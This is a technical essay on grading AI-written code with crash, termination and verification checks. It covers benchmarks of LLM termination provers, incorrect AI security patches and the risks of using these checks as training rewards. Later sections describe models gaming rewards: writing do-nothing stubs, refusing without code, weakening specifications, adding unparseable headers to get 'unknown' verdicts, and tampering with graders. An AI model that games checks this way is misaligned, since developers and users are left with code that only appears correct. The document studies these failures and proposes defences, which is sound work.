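Infinite recursion often crashes the program before it times out, because each call uses more of the stack until none is left. The grader then records a crash, although the fault is non-termination.

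To check whether a timed-out program is stuck, a grader can add the recurring-state assertion and rerun the failing test. Choosing at random when to save the state is enough for a loop that keeps returning to a few states. Beyer and colleagues suggest combining their assertions with an ordinary fuzzer, which would then search for endless loops without modification.

For many tasks, the time limit is closer to what the user wants than termination is, because a program that takes 292 years to finish is useless. A termination proof gives no information about speed unless it includes a bound. The ranking function hi − lo + 1 gives only a loose bound. For an array of 2³¹ − 1 elements, it allows about two billion rounds, while binary search needs at most 31. A search that checks every element in turn has the same bound, so the bound doesn't show that binary search is faster. KoAT can calculate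 upper bounds on running time as well as prove termination, and Lommen and Giesl say it would be interesting to add this to AProVE.

### Programs meant to run for ever

SV-COMP's termination property would fail a web server that works correctly, because a web server shouldn't terminate by itself. Some of the 36 intended endless loops that Pulse∞ found are in threads that wait for the next event in a queue. Vanegue and colleagues also counted loops as intended if they wait for user input or for another thread to release a lock, partly because their theory doesn't cover concurrent programs. Pulse∞ might therefore be unable to distinguish an intended wait for a lock from a deadlock, in which two threads wait for each other for ever.

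A grader can instead check that the server finishes handling each request, by leaving out the outer loop and testing the function inside it for termination. Beyer and colleagues describe a more general way to state such a requirement. The programmer marks a condition that every infinite execution must satisfy infinitely often, such as "the server is ready for a request". The tool then saves a state as before, but looks for a return to that state without the condition holding in between.

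Someone has to decide which loops are meant to run forever, because that depends on the program's purpose. Termination is therefore a generic property only for tasks whose programs should finish, which include most benchmark exercises.

### Language models as termination provers

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) tested language models on the 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. A model had to predict whether each C program always terminates and, if not, describe an endless path that a validator could check.

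The competition's scoring penalized wrong answers heavily. With one answer per program, GPT-4o scored −5,145 and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B scored 225. The researchers then took ten answers per program and counted any disagreement as "unknown", which raised GPT-4o to 546 and Qwen3-32B to 2,895. GPT-5 reached 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 3,448, which would have put them second and third, behind PROTON. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

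These scores don't show that the models can prove termination, because an answer of "terminates" earned two points without any evidence. When GPT-5 correctly said that a program could run forever, the validator accepted the path it gave only 41% of the time. GPT-5 made no formatting errors, so the rejected paths were wrong in substance. All the models scored lower on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

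The tasks and their expected verdicts are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Sultan and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, partly because renaming the functions and variables made no difference. This test rules out recall by name, but not recall of a program's structure.

The researchers also asked for a simpler kind of evidence, a condition on the inputs that describes exactly when the program runs for ever. For the looping `find` on the array [1, 3], the condition would be x > 1, because `lo` then stays at 0 for ever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right condition on 87% of its attempts for 40 short programs, and on 77% for 40 programs with products or squares. People had worked out the correct conditions beforehand. A grader doesn't have these answers, but it could run the program on an input that meets the proposed condition and look for a recurring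 state.

For programs that do terminate, a model can propose a ranking function and leave the proof to a tool. Sultan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kamath and colleagues in which language models write such functions. Checking a proposal is much easier than finding one, because the solver only has to look for a single round in which the value doesn't fall, as with the decreasing quantity in a Kani loop contract. For hi − lo + 1, it finds no such round in the correct `find`, but in the looping version it finds the one that starts with `lo` = 0 and `hi` = 1.

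As with invariants, a bad proposal can't make a faulty program pass, but it can make the proof of a correct program fail. So the grader should record a rejected proposal as inconclusive and ask for another.

It is hard to predict how often such checks would fail on AI-written code, because the fault rates from FormAI and VulBench-CPP cover memory errors and undefined behaviour, not endless loops. A grader could get a first estimate by repeating a sample of its own timed-out runs with the recurring-state assertion.

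## What can a crash-free program still get wrong?

Like the stub version of `find`, any program that does nothing passes every check for crashes and termination, whatever its task.

A program that does nothing is memory-safe, never panics and terminates, but it doesn't meet the functional specification of its task unless the task is to do nothing. So having these properties doesn't imply that a program meets its specification, however thorough the tool that checks them. A failed check is more informative, because a specification rarely allows a crash, and a program that violates these properties usually violates its specification as well.

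The stub, whose body is only `return -1;`, is easy to expose, since a single search for a value in the array gives the wrong answer. A subtler version changes only the last branch of the loop:

```c
if (a[mid] < x)      lo = mid + 1;
else if (a[mid] > x) hi = mid - 1;
else                 return lo;      // should be mid
```

This version returns a valid position, but sometimes the wrong one. In the array [1, 3, 5], it handles six of the seven searches for 0 to 6 correctly, but when searching for 3, it finds the value at position 1 and returns 0. Crash and termination checks produce the same results for this version as for the correct one, since neither check depends on the returned value.

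A wrong value can still cause a crash later. If a caller uses the stub's −1 as an index without testing it, the program reads outside the array, so checking the stub together with its caller might expose the fault. The version with `return lo` never causes this crash, because `lo` always lies inside the array at that point. BMC-Agent missed similar faults in VibeOS, where code violated its guarantees without crashing.

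### Hifitime with and without contracts

Hifitime provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Its developers first checked it only for panics, and later added statements about results.

Hifitime stores a duration as a signed number of centuries and an unsigned number of nanoseconds into the century. For example, −1.5 centuries is stored as −2 centuries plus half a century in nanoseconds. This avoids the rounding errors of floating-point numbers, but the library has to implement its own arithmetic for these pairs.

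A typical early harness creates an arbitrary duration, splits it into days, hours and smaller units, and ignores the result:

```rust
fn formal_duration_normalize_any() {
    let dur: Duration = kani::any();
    dur.decompose();
}
```

Rabotin (2023), the library's author, explains in *How Kani helped find bugs in Hifitime* that checking the result would have required a formal specification or a second implementation. He didn't think this was worth the effort for a function that mainly helps to display durations, and ordinary tests already covered many values.

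Harnesses like this found the eight categories of bugs that Hifitime's tests had missed. Most occurred near zero or near the longest and shortest durations, but they affected basic operations such as equality, negation, addition and subtraction. In one case, the code that carries surplus nanoseconds over into centuries added two 64-bit numbers, and Kani found values of about 17.5 and 1.7 quintillion, whose sum exceeds the limit of about 18.4 quintillion.

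The second phase began after many automatically generated harnesses had timed out. Delmas and colleagues added contracts, which an AI coding assistant drafted, and report six more faults:

| Fault | Effect |
|---|---|
| Conversion to nanoseconds subtracts instead of adding | wrong answer |
| Multiplication takes the absolute value of the smallest 64-bit integer | panic |
| Multiplication by a decimal number overflows to infinity | endless loop |
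| Two different moments count as equal | wrong answer |
| Two different durations count as equal | wrong answer |
| Calendar check adds to the largest possible year | overflow |

The numbers of faults don't show which phase was more effective, because the second phase examined code that the first had already improved.

### Which faults needed a contract?

Delmas and colleagues describe the six as faults that panic-freedom checks "could not express". This is wrong for the panic and the calendar overflow. The absolute value of −2⁶³ is 2⁶³, one more than the largest signed 64-bit integer, and Kani checks for such overflows by default. Hifitime's published harnesses include one called `verify_mul_i64_no_panic`, which, according to its comment, caught this fault. More likely, earlier checks missed these faults because no harness had both covered these cases and finished.

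The endless loop can also be found without a statement about results. In Hifitime's older source code, multiplying by a decimal number starts with a loop that multiplies the number by increasing powers of ten until nothing remains after the decimal point. If the number is infinite, the test for a remainder computes ∞ − ∞, which is NaN. The comparison that should stop the loop is never true for NaN, so a release build runs forever. A debug build panics when the loop counter overflows after about two billion rounds. A panic check with a low loop bound would be inconclusive, but a termination check could expose the fault.

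Delmas and colleagues say they proved the repaired loop terminates for every multiplier. However, the published harness for the whole multiplication covers only multipliers that are finite and neither very large nor very close to zero, because otherwise the solver takes too long. It therefore leaves out infinity, the simplest input that hangs the old loop.

The sign error is a purely functional fault. For durations below −1 century, the old conversion subtracted the nanosecond part:

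```
stored:    -2 centuries and 0.5 century
correct:   -2 + 0.5 = -1.5 centuries
old code:  -2 - 0.5 = -2.5 centuries
```

Nothing overflows here, so no panic check can detect the mistake. An existing test didn't detect it either because it expected the wrong answer, and the developers had to correct the test along with the code. Delmas and colleagues avoided repeating the error by deriving the contract from the documented storage format. Another clue was in the older source, where a neighbouring function did the same conversion for shorter durations and added the nanoseconds.

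The two equality faults are also silent. The old documentation described opposite durations as equal, so −15 minutes equalled 15 minutes, but the ordering still put −15 minutes first. Rust's standard library requires equality and ordering to agree, so if a equals b, neither can come before the other. Hifitime stores moments in time as durations from a reference date in 1900, so the same fault made a moment 15 minutes before that date equal to one 15 minutes after it.

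A contract based only on the documentation would have preserved this fault, because the code behaved as documented, at least for durations within a century of zero. Hifitime 4.3.0 changed both the code and the documentation, which now describes positive and negative durations as distinct.

Rust's rule about equality and ordering applies to every type, so a grader can check it without a task-specific specification, just as it checks for overflow. Of the six faults, only the sign error required someone to state what Hifitime was supposed to compute.

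### Contracts that a do-nothing function satisfies

Delmas and colleagues say that the first phase proves that operations "do not crash" and the second that they "compute correctly". The second claim is too strong for many of the contracts in Hifitime 4.3.0. The contract for `from_days`, which turns a number of days into a duration, requires only that the result be one of two extreme values or in normal form, with less than a century of nanoseconds. A function that always returned zero would satisfy this contract, as well as those for the absolute value, which must not be negative, and the sign, which must be −1, 0 or 1.

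These contracts are still useful for checking callers, but a grader can't infer correctness from a contract's presence. The grader could test a contract the way it would test a harness, by replacing the function with a stub and seeing whether the proof still succeeds.

The contract for the conversion to nanoseconds is much stronger, since it specifies the exact result. Checking the code against it revealed the sign error because the code used a different formula. In the repaired version, the contract and the code contain the same formula, so the proof now mainly protects against later changes.

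### Patches that stop the crash

An AI-written security patch can pass a crash check by removing the feature that crashed. When a fuzzer finds a vulnerability, it supplies an input that crashes the program, and a simple way to grade a patch is to run the patched program on that input and see whether it still crashes.

Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DeepDiff*, give an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The faulty function converts a name into a number and uses it as an array index without checking the upper limit. The developers added the missing check. An incorrect candidate patch also reversed the test for whether the conversion had succeeded:

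| Input | Vulnerable program | Developers' patch | Incorrect patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that gives an index outside the array | crash | rejected | rejected |
| Valid name | file created | file created | rejected |

The incorrect patch rejects every name that converts successfully, so it never reaches the bad write. It compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, but the function no longer serves its purpose.

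Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) measured how many patches that stop a crash also pass further checks. It fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes, then used a debugger to compare the program's internal values with those of a human-repaired version. On 113 relatively simple vulnerabilities, every model stopped the original crash in about 60% of cases, but passed the further checks in only 5% to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, so about 91% of its crash-stopping patches failed the further checks.

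Even this comparison was too lenient. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing and accepted five. The automatic comparison passed those five but also seven that the experts had rejected. These are old models, and Meta's basic patch generator could change only one function at a time, so the failure rate doesn't apply to current agents.

Newer agents do much better, but a large gap remains between stopping a crash and fixing the program correctly. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 tasks in C and C++. The three best agents stopped the supplied crash in over 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to between 75% and 82% when the patches also had to prevent crashes from related inputs, and to roughly half when they also had to preserve the program's behaviour. Across all 11 agents, the crash-only score was on average 1.83 times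 the full score, so roughly 45% of the patches that stopped the supplied crash failed at least one of the other two requirements.

That share probably overstates the problem for typical vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the real fault lies outside the functions that were active at the crash, so an agent that edits the code near the crash is likely to miss it. They also required each patch to produce the same output as one reference patch, although some tasks may allow several reasonable outputs.

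One of their examples comes from mruby, a small implementation of the language Ruby. Its compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array once there are 15, but a wrong constant left them unpacked in one case. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as a pointer to an array and read invalid memory. The developers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array.

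The patch stopped the reported crash but didn't repair the call. If the first argument is an array, the new check passes and the program uses that array's contents as the complete list of arguments. This error is silent, like those caused by replacing an `unwrap` in Rust with a default value. A similar call to another method can still read invalid memory, because the patch guards only one of several places that read arguments.

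### Stricter grades for patches

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, a patch had to stop every valid crashing input that any team had submitted for the vulnerability, and also pass functionality tests (Sheng et al., 2025, *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*). Pooling the inputs makes it harder for a patch to pass by checking for one particular crash.

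Even with such rules, many wrong patches can pass. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Code and Team Atlanta, a leading entrant in the competition, in which 16% to 38% of the generated patches passed all automatic validation but were wrong.

*From finding to fixing* describes similar checks for the automated patches Google offers to open-source projects. Each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. During the beta phase, Google's engineers also review the patches before sending them to maintainers, which is sensible given the failure rates above.

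More extensive testing doesn't always show whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarises an audit of 877 patches that had passed the usual tests on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of ordinary software faults. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. Generated tests found suspicious differences from the reference patch in 260, of which 215 had passed the developers' tests. People examined 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified the intended behaviour precisely enough.

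### Cheap checks on results

A grader doesn't need a full specification to catch most of the silent faults described here:

| Fault | A cheap check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Stub version of `find` | search for a value in the array |
| `find` with `return lo` | search for every element of [1, 3, 5] |
| Hifitime's sign error | convert a duration to nanoseconds and back |
| Hifitime's equality faults | check that equal values have no order |
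| OpenSC patch that rejects every name | compare with the old program on a valid name |
| mruby patch in the wrong place | make a similar call to another method |

Ordinary tests are the simplest addition. They are most useful when their expected answers come from the task statement or another independent source. Hifitime's incorrect test shows the danger of copying expected answers from the program's own output.

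A round-trip check applies two operations that should cancel each other. For `find`, a harness can choose a position in a sorted array, search for the value there, and check the result:

```c
int k = nondet_int();
__CPROVER_assume(0 <= k && k < n);
int r = find(a, n, a[k]);
assert(0 <= r && r < n && a[r] == a[k]);
```

This catches both the stub and the version with `return lo`. It doesn't test searches for absent values, so a version that ends with `return 0;` instead of `return -1;` would pass. Requiring every result other than −1 to be the position of `x` would catch this mistake too. For binary search, these few lines are the full specification, but most tasks are harder to describe.

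Converting a Hifitime duration to nanoseconds and back catches the sign error, because −1.5 centuries comes back as −2.5. This round-trip check doesn't require knowing the correct number of nanoseconds, but it can miss two matching mistakes that cancel out. For example, a compressor and decompressor that both copy their input unchanged pass the check.

The check also depends on how the program compares values. A conversion that turned −15 minutes into 15 minutes would have passed under Hifitime's old definition of equality. Comparing the stored centuries and nanoseconds directly would have been safer.

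Algebraic laws relate several results to one another. With N for the conversion to nanoseconds, one such law is

N(a + b) = N(a) + N(b)

If a and b are both −0.75 century, the right side is −1.5 centuries, but the old conversion makes the left side −2.5, so this law also exposes the sign error. The law needs a restriction on its inputs, though, because Hifitime caps results at its longest and shortest durations, and the law fails near those limits even when the code is correct.

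Wrong code can easily satisfy a single law. Subtraction that always returns zero satisfies a − a = 0, and addition that always returns zero satisfies a + b = b + a. Also requiring a + 0 = a rules out the faulty addition, so a grader should use several laws together.

Such checks can be fast as well as short. Delmas and colleagues report that their proofs of algebraic laws each took at most 1.1 seconds and their round-trip proofs at most 4.5 seconds. Other functions are much harder to check. According to Hifitime's harness file, proofs for rounding durations timed out with every solver the developers tried, and the proof for splitting a duration into units took 524 seconds.

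For a patch, the old program can supply the expected answers. Sarker and Lahiri run both versions on inputs that didn't crash the old one and compare the values they write to memory. If V is the vulnerable program, Vₚ the patched one and B the set of harmless inputs tried, the patch passes if

Obs(V, x) = Obs(Vₚ, x) for every x in B

where Obs is the behaviour being compared. The check found 64% of the patches that changed behaviour on harmless inputs, up from 6% with existing validation. Using a language model to propose inputs that reveal a difference raised this to 79%, although such proposals can be wrong.

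The old program isn't always a reliable guide. In another OpenSC case, the developers' patch also made a function stop after an error that the old version had ignored. The comparison flags this deliberate improvement as a change in behaviour, so a person has to decide whether the developers intended it.

Comparing a patch with the vulnerable program can also miss errors that the two share. The vulnerable mruby probably gives the same wrong result as the agent's patch when the first argument is an array, so the comparison would show no difference. Shen and colleagues can catch this error because they compare patches with a repaired program, but a grader has no repaired program when the vulnerability is new.

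## What happens when these checks become training rewards?

A grade used as a training reward changes the programs that the model writes later. In reinforcement learning for code, the model writes several programs for the same task, a tool checks each one, and a script turns the results into numerical rewards. Training then uses these rewards to update the model.

Many recent experiments use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the programs written for one task with each other. If program i has reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

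Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every program in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

With generic checks, any request for a program can become a training task. This is risky because training reinforces any program that passes every check, including one that does nothing.

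A repair loop uses the same verdicts but doesn't train the model. ESBMC-AI, an early example, shows a language model ESBMC's counterexample and asks for a corrected program. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a newer system in which GPT-5.4 writes C code with an ACSL specification and revises both when Frama-C's WP plug-in can't prove them. Because the model doesn't change, a shortcut in a repair loop affects only one program, but rewarding that shortcut in training can lead the model to use it on every task.

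### Three reward designs

Consider three versions of `find`: the overflowing one, which works on ordinary inputs, the correct one and the stub. The tests search for the values 0 to 6 in the array [1, 3, 5]. The overflowing and correct versions pass all seven tests, and the stub passes the four in which the value is absent. Suppose that the checker detects the overflow, and that a script calculates the reward in one of these ways:

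- **Safety alone:** 1 if the checker finds no fault, otherwise 0.
- **Weighted sum:** 0.6 times the share of tests passed, plus 0.4 if the checker finds no fault.
- **Tests as a gate:** 0 unless the program passes every test, then 0.5, plus another 0.5 if the checker finds no fault.

The table gives each reward, with the advantage in brackets for a group of these three programs.

| Reward design | Overflowing | Correct | Stub |
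|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 0 (−1.41) | 1 (+0.71) | 1 (+0.71) |
| Weighted sum | 0.60 (−1.09) | 1 (+1.32) | 0.74 (−0.23) |
| Tests as a gate | 0.50 (0) | 1 (+1.22) | 0 (−1.22) |

With the weighted sum, only the correct version has a positive advantage when all three versions are in the group. But early in training the model may not yet have written a correct version. In a group with only the working program and the stub, the stub has the higher reward, so training moves the model from working code towards the stub. If the stub passes a share q of the tests, the working program scores higher only if the weight on tests exceeds 1/(2 − q), which is 0.7 here.

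*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses the weights 0.6 and 0.4, with safety scores from Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for insecure patterns. In the paper's pilot evaluation, Bandit found no problems in any program. The safety term was therefore 1 for every program, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the weights are good.

The gate avoids the stub problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes the same design for speed, where only correct programs earn more for running faster. But on a hard task every program may fail the tests, in which case all the rewards are 0 and the safety check contributes nothing.

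A gate also depends on good tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 19.4% of 873 solutions from a coding model's training data passed their tests even though they behaved differently from the real fix in a case the task described. Having a language model write extra tests doesn't reliably solve this, because 61.9% of the tests written for this purpose failed on the correct solution.

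### Training on an analyser's verdicts

There is little direct evidence about training on verdicts from sanitizers or bounded model checkers. The nearest experiments use security analysers, a style checker and deductive verifiers. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) used a compiler's static analysis as feedback, and *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combined program analysis with functional tests.

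In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the verdicts of CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser. In Python code, it looks for faults such as files left open and commands that an attacker can alter. When secure answers earned a reward of 1 and insecure ones earned 0, the models learned that an answer without code always counts as secure. Liu and colleagues then gave the full reward only to answers containing secure code. Refusals without code earned 0.8, because some training prompts asked for malicious programs.

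Even a reward of 0.8 for refusing is generous, because refusing earns more on average than writing a program whenever fewer than 80% of the model's programs for a prompt would pass CodeGuru. The training data also included 46,000 coding tasks graded by tests and 11,000 security questions for which a refusal earned nothing, and this probably limited how often the model refused.

The results for a model with 14 billion parameters, in per cent, separate the reinforcement learning from an earlier stage in which the model imitated good answers:

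| Measure | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, CyberSecEval | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| Secure code, CodeLMSec | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| Harmless requests answered with secure code | 83.9 | 84.7 | 97.3 |
| Secure code that also works, CWEval | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Functional tests, HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Functional tests, MBPP+ | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

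Reinforcement learning made the code more secure without more refusals or lower test scores. The model didn't just learn CodeGuru's quirks, since it also improved on CodeLMSec, which uses a different analyser, CodeQL. However, its score didn't change on CWEval, where a program must be both secure and functional. CWEval apparently has only about 25 tasks here, since every score is a multiple of 4%.

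The security prompts had no tests, so the reward didn't require the code to do what the prompt asked. A program that only prints a greeting would have earned the full reward. The test-graded tasks may have prevented this indirectly, by training the same model to write working code.

### Preserving function without tests

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* that static analysers are poorly suited to this kind of training because they cover a fixed set of faults, are slow, and often need code that compiles. Speed may be the easiest of these problems to fix. Liu and colleagues analysed thousands of programs in under a minute by sending them to CodeGuru in batches. Model checking is slower. At the 60-second limit used for VulBench-CPP, checking 1,000 programs could take almost 17 hours of processor time,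 or ten minutes on 100 processors, which is about as long as a whole training step took in PurpCode.

Wu and colleagues used a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities as the judge. They had no tests for their tasks, so they compared each new program with the one that the model wrote before training. The reward is

r = format + v + ℓ + v·ℓ·(1 + s)

The format term is 1 for properly marked code, and v is 2 if the judge finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term ℓ is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, and −2 if it is less than half as long. The similarity s, from 0 to 1, measures how alike the two programs are in structure, ignoring names.

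A secure program with the same length and structure as the old one earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8. An unchanged insecure program earns 2, and an empty one earns the least, 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. But the reward doesn't detect subtler errors. If the old program is the correct `find`, the version with `return lo` instead of `return mid` also earns 8, because only a name has changed.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, Wu and colleagues compared their method, SecCoderX, with two older ones that don't use this kind of reward:

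| Method | Secure code, CyberSecEval | Function score, same tasks | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security training | 61.5% | 54.3% | 79.9% |
| ProSec | 69.3% | 25.7% | 59.5% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 39.4% | 62.1% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 56.5% | 82.7% |

All three methods improve security by similar amounts, but the older ones lose much of the code's functionality. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found the same pattern in existing techniques, whose security gains came mainly from removing the vulnerable code or producing irrelevant output.

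The comparison has weaknesses. A language model assigned the function scores in the middle column. On CWEval, which has real tests, SecCoderX's function score fell from 60.2% to 56.1% while security rose from 33.6% to 38.7%. Liu and colleagues also found no loss of function when they applied ProSec to a different model, so whether a method reduces function depends on the model or the setup.

When Wu and colleagues removed the vulnerability reward, functionality rose by 3.4 percentage points and security fell by 6.0. Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.6 points. Removing the length term, which they had added to discourage empty programs, lowered security by 5.7 points but slightly raised functionality. The model therefore didn't shift towards empty programs without the length term, perhaps because the similarity term also discourages them.

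### A style checker that beat tests

One experiment seems to contradict the worry about rewards that ignore function. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained DiffuCoder, a model that fills in a whole program over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. They used one reward at a time and then measured how many problems the model solved:

| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
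|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9% | 60.8% | 14.9% |
| Pylint score | 67.1% | 61.7% | 15.5% |
| Code parses | 52.0% | 58.3% | 7.3% |
| Answer contains extractable code | 65.2% | 57.7% | 14.0% |

Pylint, a Python checker that reports likely errors and poor style, gave better results as a training reward than the tests did. This is probably because most of the model's programs failed the tests during training, so the programs in a group often all got the same reward. Pylint gives a graded score to almost any program.

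The result is weaker evidence for static analysis than it looks. Rewarding answers just for containing code that a script could extract produced almost the same score on HumanEval, so most of the gain there doesn't depend on what Pylint checks. Pylint also warns about unused arguments, so a stub that ignores its inputs loses points under Pylint but would get full marks on a crash check. Ouyang and colleagues found that the benefit of Pylint was smaller and less consistent on a second model.

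### Training on proofs

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in deductive verifier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a 35-billion-parameter model to write programs and proofs for given functional specifications. The reward gives partial credit for each type of statement the verifier must prove. When the model writes both the code and the proof, guarantees about results have weight 1, safety conditions such as array bounds 0.5, and termination 0.25.

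One of their examples is a search through an array, with three guarantees about the result. A stub that always returns the array's length satisfies two of them, so it would earn about two-thirds of the credit for guarantees. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2 on top of the partial credit, which makes stopping at the stub unattractive once the model sometimes finds a proof. The whole scale is:

| Submission | Score |
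|---|---|
| Complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof without cheating | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The share of new tasks the model solved rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. It reached only 71.0% when the reward was 1 for a complete proof and 0 for anything else. Ma and colleagues selected the best version of each model using the same tasks they report results on, so both final figures are probably a little high, but this can't explain such a large gap.

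In another experiment, the model also had to repair the corresponding fault in a real Python project. The share of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. On the training tasks, the reward included the hidden tests, so the improvement doesn't come from the verifier alone.

Partial credit can also backfire. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gave some reward to Dafny code that compiled but didn't verify, and the model settled on templates that compiled but proved nothing. The model also returned constants when the specification was weak. For example, the specification for a task about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative. A reward for crash freedom is even weaker, because it places no condition on the answer.

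### Weakened checks

If the model writes part of the specification, it can earn reward by making the check easier. *Re:Form* (2025) trained a model to write Dafny specifications for existing code, but the model produced weak ones that the verifier accepted trivially. The paper added a reward for logically stronger specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) gives zero reward to any answer that adds an assumption, changes the code under test or contains an empty guarantee such as `ensures true`.

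Ma and colleagues compare the submitted specification with the original and reject any difference. Before the model starts, they also count the statements to be proved, so it can't gain by adding trivial ones. A grader that checks only for crashes can apply the same rules by using its own harness, searching submissions for commands such as `__CPROVER_assume`, and keeping the compiler and checker settings fixed.

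Code that the tool can't analyse needs a rule too. In the scheme of Ma and colleagues, a program that doesn't compile produces no failed proofs, so their formula would give it the maximum partial credit. As a precaution, they set its score to 0 instead. They don't report that a model exploited the gap.

A model that can run commands might also tamper with the grader. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each patch in a separate environment, so that changes to the model's own environment can't affect the tests. The developers also deleted project history that could reveal the solution. A second model inspected solutions that passed, and those it classified as successful cheating received zero reward.

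### False alarms as a learning signal

Suppose a checker raises a false alarm on a share f of clean programs and misses the fault in a share m of faulty ones. If a pass earns 1 and a flag 0, a clean program earns 1 − f on average and a faulty one earns m. The difference is

J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − f − m

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that grading errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive, but that training favours the wrong programs if J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial grading errors confirmed that this change happens at zero. A tool that flags 30% of clean programs and misses 10% of faulty ones has J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6, so it could still be a usable reward.

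Random errors in the checker do surprisingly little harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average test score during training was 0.892 when the checker rejected 5% of correct programs and accepted 5% of incorrect ones. The score fell to 0.869 with both rates at 30%, and to 0.781 with both at 50%, where J is zero. Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences between them are unreliable.

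Static analysers and model checkers make systematic errors, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. For example, simple range analysis raises a false alarm about `a[mid]` in the correct `find`, but can usually prove that a loop over every element stays inside the array. Training on such alarms could teach a model to replace binary search with a slower linear search, which passes the same functional tests unless they have a tight time limit.

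J could even be negative in practice. Among the VulBench-CPP programs that ESBMC decided, it flagged 55% of those with a sanitizer error and 60% of those without. If the sanitizer reports were fully accurate, J would be about −0.05, and training on ESBMC's verdicts would slightly favour faulty programs. Sanitizers miss many faults, so the true value may well be positive. Anyone who plans to use a checker as a reward should first measure its J on programs with known faults.

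A second check on rejected programs can reduce false alarms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this approach on mathematics problems, where a fast checker often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. A small language model reviewed the rejected answers. For code, running the program on the counterexample's input would be safer, because a language model may dismiss a real fault.

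### Unknown verdicts in training

Unknown verdicts must also be assigned a reward, and a poorly chosen one does more harm in training than in a one-off grade, because the model can change its code to get more or fewer unknowns. If unknown counts as a pass, a model writing C++ could earn full safety marks by starting every program with `#include <bits/stdc++.h>`, which ESBMC 8.0 can't parse. The model wouldn't need to understand why this works, since training reinforces any habit that raises the reward.

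If an "unknown" result counts as a failure, the model has an incentive to avoid loops and large data structures, even in tasks that need them. Rewarding only programs that pass the tests limits this problem, because a program that avoids a necessary loop will usually fail them.

Another option is to leave undecided programs out of the group when calculating advantages, so that the update neither rewards nor punishes them. In the gated design, the grader would do this only for programs that pass the tests, and programs that fail would still earn 0. If many programs remain undecided, the grader can run sanitizers on the test inputs and give the lower reward of 0.5 to those with a reported error. It should also track the share of unknown verdicts during training, since a sudden rise may mean the model has found a way to stop the checker from working.
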